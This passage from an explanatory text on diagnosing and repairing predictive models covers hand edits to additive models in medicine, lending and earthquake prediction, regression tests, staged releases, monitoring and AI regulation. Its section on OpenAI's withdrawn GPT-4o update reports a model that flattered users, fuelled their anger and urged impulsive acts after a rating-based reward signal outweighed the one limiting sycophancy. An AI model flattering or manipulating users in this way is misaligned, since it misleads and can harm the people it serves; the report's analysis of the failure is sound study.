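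The predicted risk for patients over 100 had dropped to about that of people 30 years younger, so they also raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. But the edit affected only 28 patients, so it introduced errors for 7% of them. Both misclassified patients had survived, but the edited model predicted that they would die. The panel of affected groups showed that the 28 were disproportionately women. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown any of these effects. The sample also came from the training data, so it was not an independent test.

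### A doctor's edits to a sepsis model

A second doctor used GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital data covered 26,564 children. The doctor removed a peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F, because there was no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The doctor also flattened a dip at 103–104°F that might have made some feverish children look healthier than they were.

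To remove small dips in the curve for fast breathing, the doctor could use a straight line or isotonic regression. A straight line would have been smoother, but it would also have removed a flat stretch covering many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The doctor chose isotonic regression because it kept the flat stretch.

Some edits depended on which kind of mistake the doctor considered worse. Very low blood pressure readings were probably measurement errors, and only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had them. The doctor still raised the predicted risk for these readings, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a prostate cancer screening model differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

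In 2022, they planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. Such a study would provide much better evidence than accuracy on old records, because the edits were meant to make future care safer.

### What seven data scientists thought

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to spend about an hour editing a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. Four worked in finance, two in health care and one in media. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the tool 6.1 on average for ease of use and 7.0 for enjoyment. All had seen strange patterns in their own models, and most already used indirect repairs, such as removing features or retraining with different settings until the curves looked right.

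These ratings show that people liked the tool, not that it improved their models. The participants had also volunteered through the website of the library that produces these models, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most.

Their disagreements are more informative, because participants who saw the same curve would have released different models. The loan model predicted that people with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay than people with a little more. Five participants thought the pattern made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of them removed it anyway, one because they thought other features already covered inexperience and the other because they didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

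One participant considered it more "objective" to retrain until the model learned the expected pattern. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The first view seems only partly right, since retraining until a curve looks right also imposes a belief, and leaves less of a record.

### Editing or retraining

Since 2022, developers have made hand editing easier. InterpretML added a built-in function that makes a curve rise or fall steadily. Researchers have also used language models to read the curves of additive models and find problems in them (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023, *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*; Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*).

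A sensible edit to a model can have significant drawbacks. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained a model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways. The model had learned that very shallow groundwater made sliding less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had moved at just two of them.

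They replaced the curves for groundwater depth and shaking strength with smooth curves that run in the expected direction, and fitted these to the parts of the old curves they trusted. For distance to the nearest river, they drew a step by hand. They then corrected the parts of the pair terms that differed most from the new curves. Accuracy on test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 errors and created 109 new ones.

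One of the new errors was at a site near a river, where the ground shook hard but stayed in place. The original model had subtracted 3.7 from the log-odds of movement because of the combination of river and shaking, and correctly predicted no movement. The edited model added 3.2 for the same combination and wrongly predicted movement. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that the original model was right for the wrong reason, because something missing from the data, such as soil type, had kept the ground in place.

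If so, the root cause is the missing soil data, and editing the curves doesn't add that data. The edited model has more plausible curves, but it predicts worse on the test sites, which all came from the same earthquake. It might still do better in a different earthquake, where the accidental pattern would not hold, but no one has tested that yet.

Another approach is to check whether the data can support the requested curve. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a method that searches a large set of nearly equally accurate additive models for one with the shape a user wants. In a diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. Some shapes that a user might request to remove the jump were not in the set, and the closest available curve still had a small step there. The repair loses almost no accuracy if the requested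 shape is in the set, but otherwise the expert is overruling the data and should have a reason, such as a treatment effect.

Retraining can change predictions that were right, and if the data, features and goal stay the same, the fault will probably return. Retraining also erases any hand edit, so someone would have to reapply it. A compromise between hand editing and plain retraining is to turn the expert's knowledge into constraints, retrain, and repeat until the expert sees nothing wrong, as in *Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models* (2024). This keeps the knowledge in the training procedure, but the constraints can still be wrong or incomplete.

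Retraining on better data is the stronger repair when better data exists. Hand editing makes most sense when a pattern is dangerous, its cause is clear, and collecting new data would take months or be unethical, as it would be with untreated pneumonia patients.

### When to leave the model alone

Sometimes the expectation needs correcting rather than the model. In the sepsis model, the safest breathing rate was about five breaths a minute below the official normal rate. This looked like a fault, but the official range for adults is 12 to 20, and healthy adults usually take only 12 to 15. The team concluded that the model had learned something true and left that part of the curve unchanged.

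In such a case, the investigator should correct whatever produced the false alarm, such as the expected answer in a test, the threshold for an alert, or the guidance that staff use to review predictions. Otherwise the next reviewer may try to fix a model that already works.

The evidence for changing an expectation should come from outside the model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang checked surprising relationships against later patients, and even the models' strongest interactions held up only about one time in nine. In the sepsis case, the outside evidence was the doctor's knowledge of how fast healthy people breathe. For the two-hour driving estimate, a notice from the road authority that the bridge is closed would be enough.

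## Carrying the finding into the next release

A repair fixes only the version of the system that contains it. The next release may have new training data, new feature code and different people working on it, and any of these can bring the fault back. The investigator therefore needs to leave a written record and a set of tests, and someone has to monitor the live system for faults the tests miss.

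### A record of the diagnosis

Suppose the income of 48 in the credit example came from a broker's website instead of a clerk. On 2 March, the broker updated its software, which then began sending incomes in thousands. A week later, loan officers questioned one applicant's score. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Symptom | On 9 March, model version 3.2 gave application 1047 a default risk of 71%. Loan officers expected less than 10%. |
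| Reference case | The same application with the income on the signed form, 48,000. Version 3.1 also gives 71% for an income of 48, so the latest update did not cause the problem. |
| Evidence | Income contributed +3.4 to the log-odds. The investigator predicted that correcting it would lower the risk to 5.7%, and the rerun gave 5.7%. All 104 applications from this broker since 2 March have incomes below 1,000, compared with 5 of about 5,000 from other sources. |
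| Cause | The lender's import code accepts incomes without checking their units. The broker's update exposed this. |
| Repair | The import code now rejects any income that arrives without a unit. Staff corrected and rescored the 104 applications and contacted everyone the lender had wrongly refused. |
| Remaining doubt | Nobody has checked the 5 low incomes from other sources. The database for training version 4 may still contain the wrong incomes. |

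The record lists the import code as the cause because, even if the broker changed its software back, the lender would still be exposed to the next supplier that changes a unit.

The last entry is probably the easiest to leave out, since people like to treat a case as closed. But later engineers need to know how sure the investigator was. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers were too sure of a diagnosis when they removed a workaround that had been hiding a deeper bug.

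### Tests that would catch its return

A regression test reruns a known case after every change and fails if an old fault has come back. For the unit error, the lender could use these:

| Test | What to run | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The case itself | The broker's original message, with an income of 48 and no unit | The import code rejects it |
| Close variants | 48 labelled as thousands; 4,000 labelled as monthly; a confirmed yearly income of 48 | The first two become 48,000, and the third stays at 48 and gets a high risk |
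| The wider group | A month of applications from every source | No source has an unusual share of incomes below 1,000 |
| The parts involved | The import code by itself; the income curve at 48 and 48,000 | Correct conversions; a contribution at least 3 higher at 48 than at 48,000 |

The first test has to start from the broker's message. If it started from the saved features, it would skip the import code and pass even if someone had deleted the repair.

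The check on the income curve could catch a new fault in the model that the other tests would miss, even though the curve was never at fault before. Suppose the lender granted most of the 104 loans after rescoring, but the training database kept the wrong incomes. Most of these borrowers repay, and they outnumber the few borrowers who really earn so little. Version 4 therefore learns that an income of 48 is fairly safe, and that income's contribution falls from +3.4 to +0.1.

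If someone then removes the unit check, application 1047 gets a risk of 8.3% with the wrong income. A test that only required a risk below 10% would pass, although the unit error is back and the model underestimates the risk for people who really earn almost nothing. The check on the curve would fail because the two contributions now differ by only 0.4. Comparing two points on the curve also avoids false alarms when retraining moves the whole curve up or down and the intercept compensates.

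Hand edits need a similar test, because retraining erases them. A hospital that had removed the protective effect of asthma from its pneumonia model could check the asthma term in every new version. It should also check the predictions for real patients with asthma, since the model may have learned the same effect through a correlated feature.

A new version of a neural network may have no part that matches the one found in the old version. It needs a new sparse autoencoder, whose features may not match the old ones. If nothing matches, the tests have to rely mainly on the model's outputs for many variants of the input.

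### Releasing the change in stages

Tests cover only the faults somebody thought of, so releasing a new version to a few users first is safer. It can run in a shadow comparison, then handle a small share of real cases while the old version remains available as a fallback.

The fewer cases a stage includes, the less likely a rare fault is to appear in it. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't occur in the first 1,000 cases, and a 5% chance that it won't occur in the first 3,000. Even when a fault occurs, the people running the release may not recognise it.

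### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

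OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, including most of those about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

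The live comparison, a staged release, failed because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could score better on these measures.

The same kind of signal was probably part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score the model's answers and make high-scoring ones more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

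The post calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new signal. The diagnosis is plausible but less well tested than the one in the credit record. It also shows how a new signal can eliminate a protection by outweighing an old signal that nobody has changed.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with behaviour block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user comparison looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and describe known limitations when it announces even small updates. It had already promised changes to training and to the hidden instructions in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

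These were mostly promises about process. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released that August, did include sycophancy scores, so the missing kind of test had at least become part of a later release. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

### Monitoring contributions as well as accuracy

OpenAI learned about its mistake within days because users could see the answers. A lender usually waits much longer because a borrower may take a year to default. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the broker's unit error caused only wrongful refusals, the model's measured accuracy might not change.

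Contributions are available as soon as the model makes a prediction, but their average could hide the error. The broker sends only 100 of the roughly 5,000 applications each week, so the error raises the average income contribution by only about 0.07, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. But the number of applications with an income contribution above +3 jumps from about 5 a week to 105. Counting extreme contributions by source would probably reveal the problem within a day or two.

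Some commercial tools track the order of the features instead. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes one that ranks features by their SHAP values in the live data and compares this ranking with the one from training. Its score, called NDCG, is

NDCG = Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ the same sum in the training order

where fᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking and a(fᵢ) is its importance in training. Suppose the training importances of income, missed payments and debt ratio are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the live order is the same, the score is 1. If the order is reversed, it is 0.81. In the case of the unit error, income was probably the most important feature already, so the score would stay at 1.

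Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found a more serious example of rankings that did not change. They trained a random forest on COMPAS data and then added strong noise to the age and race features. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. The five features with the largest SHAP values stayed the same and did not include age, so an auditor who checked only those five would have seen nothing wrong.

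A monitor that tracked age alone might have detected the change, so the result is mainly evidence against monitoring only the top features. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several alarms, including one for changes in the input data and one that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. Their combined system raised an alarm in all 22 tests. Every test used changed data, so the system's rate of false alarms on unchanged data is unknown. It also raised alarms in some tests where the model performed almost exactly as well as before, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that too many alarms could lead people to ignore them.

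Contributions can also change without any loss of accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines explanation shift as a statistical difference between the explanations of predictions on training data and on new data. Monitoring explanation shift was more sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour than monitoring other kinds of shift, but that doesn't mean it detects errors better.

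*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) warns that a change in an important feature can be misleading when the model still performs well. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not measured whether an alarm about contributions comes before the model fails, or how long before. Such an alarm is best treated as a reason to investigate, and the cause might be a unit error or simply more young applicants.

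After each release, the lender also has to recalculate the normal values that its monitor uses. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this on card payments, using a model that flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. Ozechi replaced an explanation's five highest-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. A bigger change means the explanation had identified more important features.

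Features that Ozechi chose using the original model's explanations changed the retrained models' scores only 72% to 77% as much as features chosen using the retrained models' own explanations. They still changed the scores about 14 to 16 times as much as random features. The gap between the old and new explanations did not grow over the four periods studied. The study covers only one dataset and one type of model, but it suggests that an old diagnosis can guide a new investigation even if it doesn't reliably describe the new model.

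### Has interpretability changed later releases?

There are few published cases in which an interpretability finding demonstrably changed a later version of a model. To make a convincing case, a developer would need to report the finding, the changes they made because of it, and how the next version behaved.

Developers have begun to use these tools before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests that included, for the first time, some from mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. By April 2026, an Anthropic system card had sections on the internal features behind destructive actions and on how later training affected those actions. These sections show that the company now uses interpretability to examine its models, but a documented change to the next model would be stronger evidence that findings carry into later releases. OpenAI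 tested its "provocative" feature by steering but did not report using the finding to repair a later release.

One of the closest recent examples is the training phase Guide Labs added so that Steerling-8B would respond when someone strengthened a concept. But that phase fixed a fault in the interpretability controls, not a wrong answer. Facebook's Bug2Commit case is older but fits better, because engineers used rules about the model's errors to choose new features, and the errors decreased.

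Wang and colleagues planned to follow their edited sepsis model in a hospital, but a plan isn't evidence of whether the edits helped patients. Lenders may well have made similar repairs, but they have little reason to publish the faults in their credit models. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence about how often such repairs happen, though it does mean their benefits remain mostly undocumented.

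### What the rules require

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, gives the most direct instructions on corrective action. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. Under clause 10.2, an organisation that fails to meet a requirement must correct the problem, deal with the consequences and determine the causes. It must also consider how to remove those causes so that the problem "does not recur or occur elsewhere", look for similar cases, and check whether its corrective action worked. It must keep evidence of what happened and what it did in response.

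In the credit example, rescoring the 104 applications would correct the problem, but the lender would also have to help the people it had refused, check other brokers and later confirm that the new import code worked. Another clause requires the organisation to control outside products and services that matter to its AI management, which could include the broker's data.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on the providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems used in employment, education and access to essential services:

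- Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes.
- Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner for deaths and some other cases. It must then investigate.

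After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to save the faulty version before repairing it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a few wrong credit scores would probably not qualify unless they were discriminatory.

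The EU has postponed some of these duties. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that control access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products under EU safety law.

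Article 20 is in the postponed part, so those dates apply to it. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and appear to have kept the original date of 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is also in the postponed part. An authority therefore probably could not enforce Articles 72 and 73 against a credit model before December 2027.

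In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a medical device, including software. It can get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers to describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. These plans are optional and the guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer with an approved plan is expected to follow it.

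In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the previous modified version. The comparison with the original guards against a slow decline. If each update is allowed to detect up to 1 percentage point fewer cases of a disease than the version before it, five updates could all pass while losing 5 points in total, and only this comparison would show the full loss.

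If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, as a computer fault during testing might be. This exception gives manufacturers an incentive to find an outside cause, so the evidence for one should be strong.

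An approved plan covers only the changes it lists. The list could include retraining on data from new patients, but it might not include a hand edit to correct an unexpected fault. If it doesn't, a significant edit would probably need a new application. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan.

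None of these rules requires an inherently interpretable model. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. But it doesn't prescribe a type of model, and a post-hoc explanation might be enough. The FDA's recommendations on data, retraining, testing and updates could also apply to an opaque network. The ISO standard notes that a lack of explainability can call for different safeguards, but its clause on corrective action requires only that the organisation determine the causes, whatever kind of model it uses.
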